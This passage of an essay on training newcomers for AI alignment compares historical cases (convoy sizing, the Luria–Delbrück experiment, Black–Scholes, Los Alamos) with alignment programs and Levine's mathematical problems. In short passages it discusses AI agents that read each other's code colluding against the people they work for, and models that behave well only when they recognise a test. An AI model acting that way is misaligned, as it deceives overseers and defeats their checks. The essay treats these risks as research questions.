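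Serber also taught a mistaken plan in his lectures, and about 50 people started work based on it. The mistake didn't last, because the laboratory soon made measurements that exposed it. Alignment researchers have few measurements that could settle their disagreements this way, so a wrong assumption in an alignment course could survive through many cohorts of students.

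## Restating the problem in terms newcomers already knew

A newcomer who has just finished a short course still knows much less about the field than the people already in it. This matters less if someone can restate the problem so that solving it requires little of the knowledge the newcomer lacks. Operational research, molecular biology and quantitative finance each have a famous example. In 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine tried to do the same for alignment, and others argued about whether it was possible.

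### How large should a convoy be?

Allied merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, with warships around the outside to keep German submarines (U-boats) away. The Admiralty thought large convoys were dangerous, so it preferred about 40 ships and allowed no more than 60. Its rule for escorts was three warships, plus one for every ten merchant ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that quotes Patrick Blackett's account at length, nobody seemed to know where the rule came from.

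Blackett, who by then directed the Admiralty's operational research, noticed that the rule contradicted the belief. Three convoys of 20 ships would get five escorts each, or 15 in total. If they sailed together, the rule would require only nine escorts for the 60 ships. If nine were enough to make the big convoy as safe as the small ones, the 15 available would make it safer.

His group then examined two years of losses. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 percent of them. Larger convoys averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1 percent. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so putting more ships in a convoy had not led to more sinkings.

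The group expected the Admiralty to resist and spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in what captured U-boat crews had said. It broke a merchant ship's risk into the chances that a U-boat would sight the convoy, that it would get past the escorts, and that it would then sink that particular ship. U-boats were about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. Their chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, they sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because there were always more targets than they could attack.

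The rest is school geometry. Merchant ships fill an area, while escorts guard its edge. Doubling the number of ships doubles the area but multiplies the perimeter by only √2. Suppose two convoys of 30 ships, each with six escorts, sail as one. The combined convoy has 12 escorts and a perimeter about 41 percent longer than each convoy had before, so each escort has 29 percent less perimeter to guard. The U-boats also have one convoy to find instead of two.

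After what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. Before making the recommendation, Blackett asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to sail in, according to *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name. McCue also notes that the loss figures came first and another analyst worked out the geometry afterward, so the restatement explained what Blackett had already found by going through records.

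American figures suggest that large convoys had done well mainly because a U-boat could sink only so many ships, and less because of the geometry. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report on the campaign, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. U-boats sank about one ship per convoy whether it had 20 ships or 60. Large convoys therefore lost a smaller share of their ships, even though they had hardly any more escorts than small ones and each escort had more perimeter to guard. The geometry showed how much more the navy could gain by combining the escorts as well.

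The argument left out the extra time a ship in a large convoy spends in port while the others load and assemble. In the American report's example, a ship spends 10 days at sea on each trip, and its time in port rises from 15 days to 20 when convoys grow from 30 ships to 90. The report says this would cut the cargo carried by 20 percent, though its numbers give about 17 percent.

*The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) points out that the argument also assumes U-boats slip inside the convoy and pick their targets. If they had stayed at a distance and fired salvos at the whole convoy, a larger one would have been easier to hit. Four times as many ships make a convoy twice as deep, so a torpedo crossing it is about twice as likely to hit something. In the paper's simulation of such an attack on convoy SC107, 16 U-boats sank 29 ships with one salvo each. The real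 convoy lost 15 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats. British officers had considered the danger in 1940, but the Germans never adopted the tactic.

Convoy size explains little of the sharp fall in losses after March 1943. *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, another chapter of the American report, describes how long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better-trained escort groups arrived in the same months.

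The navy might have learned about convoy size much sooner. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, a reissue of essays from the 1990s, Waters (2023) describes finding that Mediterranean convoys in 1918 had lost ships at exactly twice the rate of Atlantic ones. He could not explain this for years, until a physicist down the corridor told him that the loss rate varies inversely with convoy size. A few minutes with a calculating machine showed that the Atlantic convoys had been exactly twice as large. Waters believes that Blackett's group could have established the rule within hours if it had known about these records in the basement. That is probably too confident, since the two seas differed in other ways, but the physicist had plainly seen something that a naval historian with all the data had missed. Waters also found that Appleyard, an electrical engineer serving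 in the navy, had printed a mathematical analysis of convoy defence in 1918, but nobody had acted on it.

### Mutation or response?

If a bacteriologist adds phage to a dense culture of bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die. A few survive, and their descendants are resistant. In the early 1940s nobody knew whether contact with the phage had made the survivors resistant or whether they had mutated beforehand. Both explanations predict a small number of surviving colonies on any one plate.

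Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, recalled in his memoir that he thought of a way to separate them while watching a colleague play a slot machine at a faculty dance. The machine usually paid nothing and occasionally paid a lot. Luria ran the experiment, Max Delbrück worked out the mathematics, and they published the result in 1943.

Luria grew many small cultures separately, starting each with only a few bacteria. He then spread each culture on its own plate covered with phage and counted the survivors. If resistance is a response to phage, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant when it meets the phage, so the number of survivors varies from plate to plate only by luck. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

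Now suppose that resistance comes from mutations that occur while the culture is growing. A mutant that appears in the last generation has no time to multiply, but one that appears ten generations earlier leaves about 1,000 resistant descendants. Most cultures should therefore have few or no survivors, and an occasional one should have a jackpot.

In one run of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria, 17 had exactly one and four had more than 200. The mean count was about 29 and the variance was over 6,000. When Luria and Delbrück took repeated samples from a single culture, the counts varied about as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, so the very high counts came from differences between cultures and not from the way Luria counted.

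The cultures with no survivors also gave them the mutation rate. Suppose there are *N* cell divisions in a culture, each with a small chance *a* of producing a mutant. The chance that none of them does is

*p₀* = (1 − *a*)ᴺ ≈ *e*⁻ᵐ, where *m* = *aN* is the average number of mutations per culture.

One third of the cultures had no resistant bacteria, so *e*⁻ᵐ = 1/3 and *m* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, which takes about 240 million divisions. Resistance therefore arose about once in every 220 million divisions, a rate far too low to measure by watching individual bacteria.

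The formula for *p₀* works for any rare, independent event, so it alone can't distinguish mutation from a response to phage. If each event had been a single bacterium responding to phage, 1.10 events per culture would have produced an average of 1.10 survivors, but the actual average was 29. If an average of 29 bacteria per culture had responded independently, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no survivors.

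The variance ruled out the idea that every bacterium had the same independent chance of responding, but not more complicated possibilities, such as some families of bacteria inheriting a tendency to respond. Joshua and Esther Lederberg addressed this in 1952 by isolating resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the phage. The calculation also assumed that mutants grow as fast as other bacteria and become resistant immediately. Because the calculation involved no chemistry, Luria and Delbrück could measure how often a gene mutated without knowing what genes were made of, and a physicist could follow every step.

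### An option as a hot metal bar

In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton showed how to price a stock option without forecasting how fast the share would rise or deciding how much extra return investors wanted for taking the risk, both of which had seemed necessary. Derman (2006), in *Computing Value*, compares the method to building a molecule out of atoms, because a trader copies the option by combining simpler assets that already have a price.

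Let *V* be the price of the option, *S* the price of the share, *t* the time, *r* the interest rate and *σ* the volatility, which measures how much the share price jumps around. Suppose a trader owns one option and has sold short ∂*V*/∂*S* shares, so that a small move in the share price changes the value of both by the same amount in opposite directions. For a moment the trader has no risk. The position must then earn exactly the interest rate, or somebody could make a free profit. This gives the Black–Scholes equation:

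∂*V*/∂*t* + ½*σ*²*S*² ∂²*V*/∂*S*² + *rS* ∂*V*/∂*S* − *rV* = 0

The share's expected growth doesn't appear in the equation for the option's price, so two traders who disagree about where the share price is going should still agree on what the option is worth if they agree on the share's volatility.

The equation looks unfamiliar, but a change of variables fixes that. Let *K* be the strike price, at which the option lets its owner buy the share, and *T* the date when the option expires, and set

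*x* = ln(*S*/*K*),  *τ* = ½*σ*²(*T* − *t*),  *V* = *K* exp(*αx* + *βτ*) *u*(*x*, *τ*)

with *k* = 2*r*/*σ*², *α* = −(*k* − 1)/2 and *β* = −(*k* + 1)²/4. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

∂*u*/∂*τ* = ∂²*u*/∂*x*²

This is the equation for heat spreading along a bar, with *u* as the temperature, *x* as the position and *τ* as the time. The logarithm makes a 10 percent rise the same size step at any share price. Time has to run backward because a trader knows what the option will be worth on its last day and wants its value today, while a physicist knows the starting temperature and wants a later one. The exponential factor removes the terms that come from interest.

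Physics students learn to solve the heat equation by averaging the starting temperatures, weighted by a bell curve that widens over time. The same method gives a price of $10.45 for a one-year call option on a $100 share, with a strike price of $100, an interest rate of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent.

Black had a degree in physics and a doctorate in applied mathematics, but he later wrote that he had spent many days trying to solve the equation without recognising it as a form of the heat equation. He and Scholes first reached their formula another way, and their 1973 paper then gave the heat-equation solution. The physicists whom banks hired later could look up the connection instead of having to spot it themselves.

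To get an equation this simple, Black and Scholes assumed that volatility stays constant, that traders can adjust their holdings continuously at no cost, and that prices never jump. Derman notes that the standard model describes smooth price movements without the crashes that occur in real markets, an omission that later proved expensive.

### What the restatements had in common

Each restatement removed the need to understand something that experts had thought essential. Blackett didn't have to know how U-boat captains chose their targets, because the number of ships they sank barely depended on the size of the convoy. A quant could price an option without an opinion about the company. In the most extreme case, Luria and Delbrück learned about bacterial heredity while knowing nothing about its mechanism.

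The people who worked out what to remove already knew the subject well. Blackett was a former naval officer who had worked on the U-boat problem at Coastal Command, Delbrück had studied phage for about five years, and Black and Scholes had worked on finance for several. They were outsiders by training but no longer newcomers. Blackett also wasn't given the question of convoy size. His assignment was to measure how well escorts protected convoys, and he later wrote that operational research groups had found most of the vital problems themselves.

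Someone would also have noticed if any of the three answers were wrong. The Admiralty counted its lost ships, other laboratories could repeat the plate experiments, and an exchange in Chicago published option prices every day.

The cases differ in whether anyone could react to the answer. Bacteria went on mutating at the same rate after 1943. U-boat captains could have changed tactics, and traders did change how they traded once they had the formula. Derman draws a similar distinction between physics, where the laws rarely change, and finance, where "you're playing against people like yourself".

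### An invitation to mathematicians

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 13 September 2026) is the most systematic attempt to restate alignment for outsiders. Levine arranged the survey by mathematical field so that readers can turn straight to their own. Logicians and game theorists get problems about cooperation between AI systems, and probabilists get problems about what an agent wants and believes. Algebraists can work on how AI models represent concepts, and analysts and geometers on how models learn. Each section explains why the subject matters for safety, goes through at least one theorem and ends with an open problem meant for mathematicians new to AI safety.

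The survey has a public repository, whose AI-generated problems fall under eight research agendas. Levine was the commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* who had just put these problems online.

His first problem concerns programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary players can't verify what the other will do, so they defect. A program that can read the other's code could instead cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would refuse to cooperate with an equivalent program written in a different programming language.

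A program called FairBot does better. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it looks as if they should wait forever and defect, since each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose PA can prove the statement "if PA can prove *P*, then *P* is true." Then PA can prove *P*. In symbols, with □*P* for "*P* has a proof in PA":

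if PA ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then PA ⊢ *P*

Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *P* existed, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, which would make *P* true. This reasoning is only about what two programs do, so it can be carried out in PA, and PA proves □*P* → *P*. Löb's theorem then guarantees a proof of *P*, so both FairBots cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do.

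This FairBot may search forever, so no one could use it. Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher, analysed a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols, and two copies of it cooperate once *k* is large enough. Levine asks how large that is, or more exactly, how many symbols the shortest proof of *P* might take if the proof of □*P* → *P* takes *k*. As an easier start, he suggests writing two simple programs, running the search in a weak logical system and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

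The answer matters because a program has limited computing resources. If the first proof takes 1,000 symbols and the length of the second grows as the square, the second takes about a million symbols, which a computer can check easily. If it grows as the fifth power, the second takes a million billion. Even a proof of a million symbols is useful only if the program can find it, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. The program can avoid this search if someone else supplies the proof. Levine cites a project that writes such proofs automatically for pairs of programs and checks them by computer.

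### What the solution would do for safety

With a good bound, people who design simple automated agents, such as programs that negotiate contracts, would know how much computing it takes for two such programs to trust each other. A bad bound would also be useful, because it would favour a rival approach in which each program runs the other's code and responds to what it does.

It would do much less for the AI models that people worry about. FairBot needs a proof about its opponent's behaviour, and nobody knows how to prove much of interest about what a large neural network will do in a conversation or on a long task. Having the code doesn't help, because the behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The problem also assumes that cooperation between AI systems is good. Levine acknowledges that AI agents that can read each other might collude against the people they work for, in ways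 that people could neither match nor detect. Better bounds would also help agents collude.

So a mathematician could solve this problem completely without making current AI models much safer. Levine illustrates the general risk with an imaginary AI tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician meant.

His second problem seems more promising. Suppose an AI agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which works better. The experimenter varies the probability that a patient has the condition, tells the agent that probability each time, and watches when the agent switches treatments. If the agent believes that treatment A cures 90 percent of patients with the condition and 30 percent of those without it, while treatment B cures half of all patients, it should switch to A when the probability passes one third.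 An experimenter who sees it switch there learns something about its beliefs without looking inside it. Richens and Everitt proved that enough experiments of this kind reveal an approximate model of how the agent thinks the world works, if the agent performs well across all of them. Levine asks how many experiments that takes when the agent's choices are partly random.

This problem is closer to what a safety tester wants to know. But the theorem assumes that the experimenter already knows what the agent wants, which is often in doubt. If neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs are known, many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

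### An earlier attempt

The FairBot theorem came from an earlier effort to interest mathematicians in alignment. From about 2012 to 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, often told people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that MIRI tried to divide the problem into "fun little" pieces for mathematicians. The commenter says MIRI later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time, and wonders whether the strategy ever drew in anyone who would otherwise have lost interest, or produced anything clearly useful.

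MIRI's work did produce mathematics. One of its questions was how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. In 2016 its researchers answered with a method called logical induction. The method treats each statement as a stock whose price, between 0 and 1, is the statement's probability. It requires that no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Black and Scholes used a similar idea when they priced options by ruling out riskless profits.

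By the standards of most mathematical programs, this was a success, because people made a vague question precise and then solved it. But the solution is far too slow to run in a real AI system, and it didn't tell MIRI how to align one. An outsider who had spent two years on logical induction could reasonably have felt that the problem was worthwhile, even though most of the field's original problem would have remained unsolved. MIRI's experience is the best evidence available on what Levine's repository might achieve, though it is only one case and involved few people.

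### Can anyone parcel out the problem?

Commenters on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argued over whether this approach could work. One doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts that matter. This commenter thought the important work requires staying with an unresolved question for years and continually revising the basic concepts, which few people seem inclined to do. The commenter admitted this doubt might be wrong ("Or maybe I'm deluded, who could know"), but guessed that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

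Another commenter objected more specifically that some alignment problems require proofs about arbitrary programs, and that most questions of this sort are intractable because programs are so varied. Mathematicians make progress in such areas by sticking to cases with enough structure, which may not be the cases that matter for AI. Other problems are badly defined. For example, an agent might need to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Nobody knows what a correct theory of this would look like, so somebody has to do philosophy before a mathematician has anything to prove. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed with the commenter.

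One commenter also worried that newcomers could do harm. The commenter argued that the people who entered the field early were unusually good at judging what would help, and that average judgment gets worse as more people join. The commenter also cited a distinction from late 2025 between legible safety problems, which company leaders and governments can easily understand, and illegible ones. Companies are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. If outsiders solve only the legible problems, companies may release systems sooner, with the illegible ones still unsolved. This is a serious difficulty for anyone restating problems for outsiders, because a restated problem is nearly always a legible one. The concern is weaker if companies would release their systems even with legible problems unsolved.

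Other commenters thought there was already plenty to do. They suggested the Alignment Research Center, the work on mathematical foundations at ARIA (a British government research agency), a new organisation called Resolution, and the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to build a mathematical theory of learning agents that would support alignment. Kosoy gives newcomers a list of projects to choose from. In a typical project, the newcomer makes rigorous an idea that the agenda only outlines. This avoids some of the trouble with ready-made puzzles, because the newcomer works on part of a larger argument and can ask Kosoy what that part is for.

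The two camps disagree less than it seems. The pessimists are mostly talking about finding the right question, and the optimists about the work that follows. AI has made that later work less scarce. The discussion started with a post complaining that amateurs are getting AI models to prove career-making theorems with a single prompt. Those models do well on precise problems such as Levine's question about Löb's theorem. If so, a mathematician may now be more useful for deciding whether a problem captures what matters than for solving it.

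### The case alignment most resembles

Some alignment work is like the convoy problem. A company that records how often its monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent already has data and a number it wants to improve, so an outsider who is good with statistics could start right away. MIRI's problems are more like option pricing, because they have exact solutions in a simplified world. But traders could immediately use the Black–Scholes formula on real options, while no existing AI system fits the assumptions of the FairBot theorem.

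The central question in alignment looks most like the question of bacterial resistance before 1943. A model that behaves well in a test may have the aims its developers intended, or it may only have learned to behave well during tests. Another thousand good answers would fit both explanations, just as another plate of surviving bacteria would have fit both explanations of resistance. Luria and Delbrück made progress without first settling what heredity was. They found a quantity, the variance between cultures, for which the two explanations predicted very different values. Alignment researchers need something similar, and they can look for it without agreeing on a definition of alignment.

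Alignment researchers have a harder job than Luria did in one respect, because a capable AI model, unlike a bacterium, can sometimes recognise an experiment. A test that works this year may therefore stop working, just as the convoy argument would have if the Germans had started firing salvos.

The pessimists are probably right that a newcomer is unlikely to find such a test alone. Luria had worked with phage for years before watching a slot machine gave him the idea, and he needed Delbrück for the mathematics. But their understanding spread quickly. By the summer of 1945, newcomers on the phage course were selecting resistant bacteria on their first day.

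## Mentors, mixed teams and access

Luria contributed the bacteria and the experiment, and Delbrück contributed the mathematics. Most of the outsiders who did well in the four programs also worked alongside people who knew what they didn't, and could usually see the same records, prices or experiments.

### In the operations room

Blackett (1941), in *Scientists at the Operational Level*, gave a practical reason for putting scientists inside military headquarters. Operations rooms collected the signals, charts of aircraft tracks, combat reports and weather records that scientists needed, but secrecy prevented the armed services from sending most of this data to the laboratories that designed their equipment. Scientists therefore had to work at headquarters to analyse it.

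Blackett proposed in a memorandum that scientists take, for example, six months of air attacks on U-boats, explain the results numerically from the known performance of the weapons, and look for a better tactic. He thought collecting the figures was valuable in itself, because commanders' staffs often didn't know what they were achieving. The scientists could also tell the laboratories what crews needed, and tell officers what the laboratories could build. He feared that without such advice, commanders would run the war "by gusts of emotion". He based the memorandum on a talk to the Admiralty in September 1941, and the Admiralty gave him a job that December.

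The head of an RAF section ranked with a wing commander, below many of the officers he advised. But he held the title of Scientific Adviser and could see the commander-in-chief whenever he needed to. Harold Larnder, one of the first section heads, compared the scientists to a court jester in a 1943 paper reprinted in the Air Ministry history. A jester could say things that would be treason from anyone else. Larnder wanted scientists to use this privilege sparingly. He also wanted them to consult the officers concerned while writing a report, and to send it up with the officers' comments attached.

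The scientists could also influence what the RAF recorded. After each raid, intelligence officers questioned Bomber Command's crews from a standard form, which they changed as the scientists' needs changed. For instance, it included how many operations the captain had flown, as evidence of experience. The officers dropped questions as soon as they could, to spare tired crews. Some scientists took navigation courses, and a few flew on operations. In November 1945, the physicist Edward Appleton (1945) told an audience of engineers that scientists often joined bombing missions to study new weapons or tactics.

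For a short time in 1943, the RAF moved Fighter Command's scientists from headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, a few miles away. Cut off from the operations and intelligence staff, they soon did worse work, according to the Air Ministry history, and the RAF later brought them back. The history gives no measure of the decline, though, and the section had also taken on so much routine statistical work, and so many extra staff to do it, that it was losing its character as a research group.

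Coastal Command once left its scientists out of a meeting where it decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The history calls the decision "almost certainly a mistake", since the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war. Scientists could be wrong too, and Donald Bennett, who commanded the bomber force's Pathfinders, complained that they started with preconceived ideas and set out to prove them. But they rarely had the power to act on a bad idea by themselves, because officers still made the decisions.

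### What people at Los Alamos could know

General Groves wanted each person on the Manhattan Project to know only what their own job required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called this compartmentalisation the heart of security. Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax it within Los Alamos, where the scientific staff discussed problems from across the laboratory at a weekly colloquium. Groves disliked but tolerated these meetings, where a chemist could hear why the physicists needed purer plutonium and a theorist could learn that an experiment had gone badly.

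Wider access also let a spy learn more. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the Theoretical Division, had access to much of the laboratory's work, and dividing that work into compartments might have limited what he could tell the Soviet Union.

Technicians and soldiers generally had no place at the colloquium. Among them were young men from the army's Special Engineer Detachment who ran IBM punched-card machines. They were calculating how much energy an implosion bomb would release, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Richard Feynman, who took over the group, recalled in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, that Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain the project. Once Feynman had explained it, he said, the men became excited, worked through the night without supervision and invented better methods.

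Feynman said the group solved three problems in nine months before the talk and nine problems in three months after it, which is nine times the earlier rate.

This is a single anecdote that Feynman told some thirty years later about a group he had led. Telling the men the purpose of their work was also only one of the changes. Feynman had replaced a manager who, by his account, had become too absorbed in playing with the machines. The group also began running two or three problems at once, using cards of different colours to keep them apart, so that one problem could use a machine while another waited for its next step. That alone could have doubled or tripled the group's output. The men may have thought of it because they now cared about the result, but nobody tested the coloured cards with a group that hadn't been told the purpose, so most of the ninefold gain could have come from better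 organisation.

The same lecture contains better evidence that secrecy did harm. Workers at Oak Ridge were purifying uranium without knowing how it behaved. Their superiors knew roughly how much a bomb needed and avoided keeping that much in one place. This precaution was not enough, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons are far better at causing fission, so a much smaller amount of uranium in solution can start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and found people handling tanks of uranium solution like any other chemical. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger and told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety at the plant unless its staff knew how the process worked. The army let him explain, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

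The Manhattan Project often put theorists together with people who built things. John Wheeler, a theoretical physicist, spent his days listing what might go wrong with the plutonium reactors at Hanford. One worry was "poisoning", in which fission produces a substance that absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. George Graves, the lead engineer at the chemical company DuPont, followed Wheeler's calculations and entered each possible failure in a book. Each week he checked what people were doing about these failures and pressed the physicists in Chicago for experiments, as Wheeler recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Thinkers & Tinkerers*. Graves also did more than anyone else to get extra fuel tubes built into the design. In September 1944, poisoning stopped the first large reactor within a day or so of starting up. The engineers loaded the extra tubes with uranium, which gave the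 reaction enough neutrons to continue.

Engineers also advised physicists. When Ernest Lawrence had trouble with his cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, he asked K. T. Keller, the president of the car maker Chrysler, for help. Keller told Lawrence he wasn't making the parts precisely enough.

Newcomers could also argue with their seniors. Feynman recalled that Hans Bethe, his division head, would come to his office to try out ideas. Feynman forgot whom he was talking to and told Bethe he was crazy, and Bethe calmly explained why he wasn't. Bethe soon gave him a group of four people to lead. Feynman was one of the most gifted physicists of his generation, so his treatment may not have been typical.

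### Delbrück's seminars

The phage workers had no secrets to keep, and a newcomer's main difficulty was satisfying Max Delbrück, who moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) at the beginning of 1947. Many of the group gathered there in 1949 and held seminars several times a week. Delbrück insisted at these seminars that results fit logically into "some form of pretty hypothesis", according to a recollection in *Return to Caltech* (1993), part of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him. He was known for telling speakers that theirs was the worst seminar he had ever heard.

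This could be useful to people changing fields, because they learned quickly whether an experiment answered any question. It also applied to everyone. Up to 1953, about as many newcomers came from the physical sciences as from biology, and some were already senior. Jean Weigle ran the physics institute at the University of Geneva before he came to learn phage work under Delbrück.

In *The Development of a Scientific Specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins traced who in the group had taught, worked with and written papers with whom, and divided the group's history into four stages. Until about 1945 a few people shared an approach to the gene. They then became a loose network who kept in touch and passed on results. From about 1953 the network tightened into clusters of teachers and students at a few institutions, and in the 1960s it became an established specialty. By this account,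 much of the group's growth came through personal ties. Visitors also carried the methods abroad. Elie Wollman came to Caltech from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, where many of the American workers later spent time.

Mullins described a group that had succeeded, so his stages can't show that close ties caused the success. The Academy's memoir also quotes the judgment that such a group probably owes its excitement to someone with "Delbrück's charismatic force of personality". If so, another program can't easily copy the arrangement.

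Relying on one critic also has risks. Delbrück doubted for years that a phage could lie dormant in a bacterium and pass to the bacterium's descendants (lysogeny). None of the seven phages in his treaty did this readily, so his circle was unlikely to discover it by accident. André Lwoff, at the Pasteur Institute, began studying it in about 1949 and showed that it was real.

### Fischer Black and the traders

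Emanuel Derman joined a group of perhaps 10 or 20 quants at Goldman Sachs. He told Caravanos that he spent about half his time there writing software, a quarter on research and a quarter dealing with people. The traders were sharp, impulsive and loud, and he found it hard to concentrate near them. Physics had been lonelier, and when his research stalled there, he had nothing else useful to do.

Fischer Black had joined the bank in 1984. He, Derman and their colleague Bill Toy developed a model for pricing options on bonds. The formula for stock options handles these badly because a bond's price must reach a known value on the day the borrower repays it. The prices of different bonds also depend on the same interest rates, so a bank that models each bond separately can produce inconsistent prices.

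The Black–Derman–Toy model starts from a single quantity, the short-term interest rate, and adjusts its possible future values until they reproduce the market prices of bonds. Suppose the one-year rate is 5 percent, two-year bonds yield 5.5 percent and the volatility of rates is 20 percent. The model assumes that next year's rate will take one of two equally likely values, the higher about 1.49 (*e*⁰·⁴) times the lower. Only one pair of rates, roughly 4.8 and 7.2 percent, reproduces the two-year bond's market price. The three-year bond's price fixes the possible rates for the following year in the same way, and so on. The model can then price an option on any of these bonds.

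A trader would have had little use for a model that mispriced ordinary bonds, however elegant it was. Derman was learning what traders needed while he worked with Black, who had already brought a model from theory into daily use. In his memoir, Derman recalls Black's insistence on clear writing and the many drafts of their paper, which appeared in 1990 and contains very little mathematics.

### Physicists without economists

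Starting in the 1990s, other physicists applied their methods to economies and markets and called the field econophysics. They had much the same training as the quants, but most stayed in physics departments and published in physics journals, where other physicists reviewed their work.

A well-known example is a model of money that Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko published in 2000. People meet in random pairs and one hands the other some money, but nobody can go into debt. The total never changes, just as colliding gas molecules exchange energy without creating any. After many exchanges, the share of people with an amount *m* follows

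*P*(*m*) = (1/*T*) *e*^(−*m*/*T*)

where *T* is the average amount per person and plays the part of temperature. About 63 percent of people end up with less than the average, even though everyone follows the same rules.

Four economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, criticised the field in *Worrying Trends in Econophysics* (2006), though they were sympathetic to it and some had contributed to it. They complained that physicists often presented old findings as new because they didn't know what economists had already done. They also found the statistical tests weak, and thought physicists were too ready to expect universal laws like those in physics. Finally, they objected to models like the one above, in which people only pass around a fixed total. Most income in a modern economy comes from producing things, so these models leave out what economists most want to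 explain.

The physicist Joseph McCauley replied in the same year that he had made many of these criticisms himself, but he disagreed about the remedy. He argued that textbook economics had done so badly against data that physicists would gain little by building on it. Yakovenko defended the money model by distinguishing money from wealth. A factory adds to wealth, but ordinary people can't create money by trading with each other. This is a fair answer about money, but it doesn't explain the growth of income. Yakovenko later wrote a review of the subject with the economist J. Barkley Rosser, in which they discussed the objection at length.

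An economist working alongside the econophysicists would probably have raised the point about production in the first week. But the lack of such colleagues doesn't explain all of the difference between econophysics and quantitative finance. Quants had a narrower task and traders waiting to use their results, while econophysicists studied whole economies, which economists also find hard. Some physicists worked in both fields. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a leading econophysicist, helped run an investment firm, and his work on how individual orders move prices drew on detailed trading data.

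### Mentors and research managers

Alignment's entry programs recognise the value of a guide. MATS gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. The manager helps with planning and obstacles so that the mentor can spend meetings on the research. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues surveyed 63 scholars (as fellows were then called) and their mentors for *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program for 38 percent of the scholars.

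The survey also asked what research management was worth:

| Median answer | Mentors | Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained | 4 | 10 |

These are guesses, and they don't fit together well. The mentors' answers imply that they valued their time at $750 an hour. The scholars' ten hours is about 2.5 percent of ten weeks' full-time work, but they reported 10 percent. The medians come from separate questions, so they needn't match exactly. Still, a comparison of fellows with and without a research manager would be much more convincing.

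Of the mentors, 95 percent said that time spent on one more scholar would come out of their own projects. This limits how far a program can grow by admitting more newcomers. Still, many researchers want to mentor. According to MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors for the winter of 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but the program had room for about 80. The typical scholar in that cohort shared a mentor with two others.

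### Scientists from further away

PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) recruits people who study intelligent behaviour in the natural and social sciences, such as biologists and economists, and pairs them with alignment researchers. It is closer to Blackett's mixed sections than MATS is. In PIBBSS's retrospective on its 2024 fellowship, six of eight mentors rated the results at least 7 out of 10, and most thought the mentoring more useful than their typical work. These ratings are weak evidence of how well outsiders do in general, because there were few mentors and all had chosen to take part. The 2024 fellows were more senior than the 2023 fellows and worked more with current AI systems. The organisers concluded that fellows needed more technical help with experiments.

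*Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post from inside MATS, explains why MATS itself is poorly suited to some of these people. It focuses on "connectors", researchers who turn loose theory into experiments and sometimes start a new line of work. According to the post, connectors often take years to develop, and the ideal training program would last 12 to 24 months. At the time, MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and selected people to fit its established mentors. Its new residency solves at least the problem of length.

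### Whose question?

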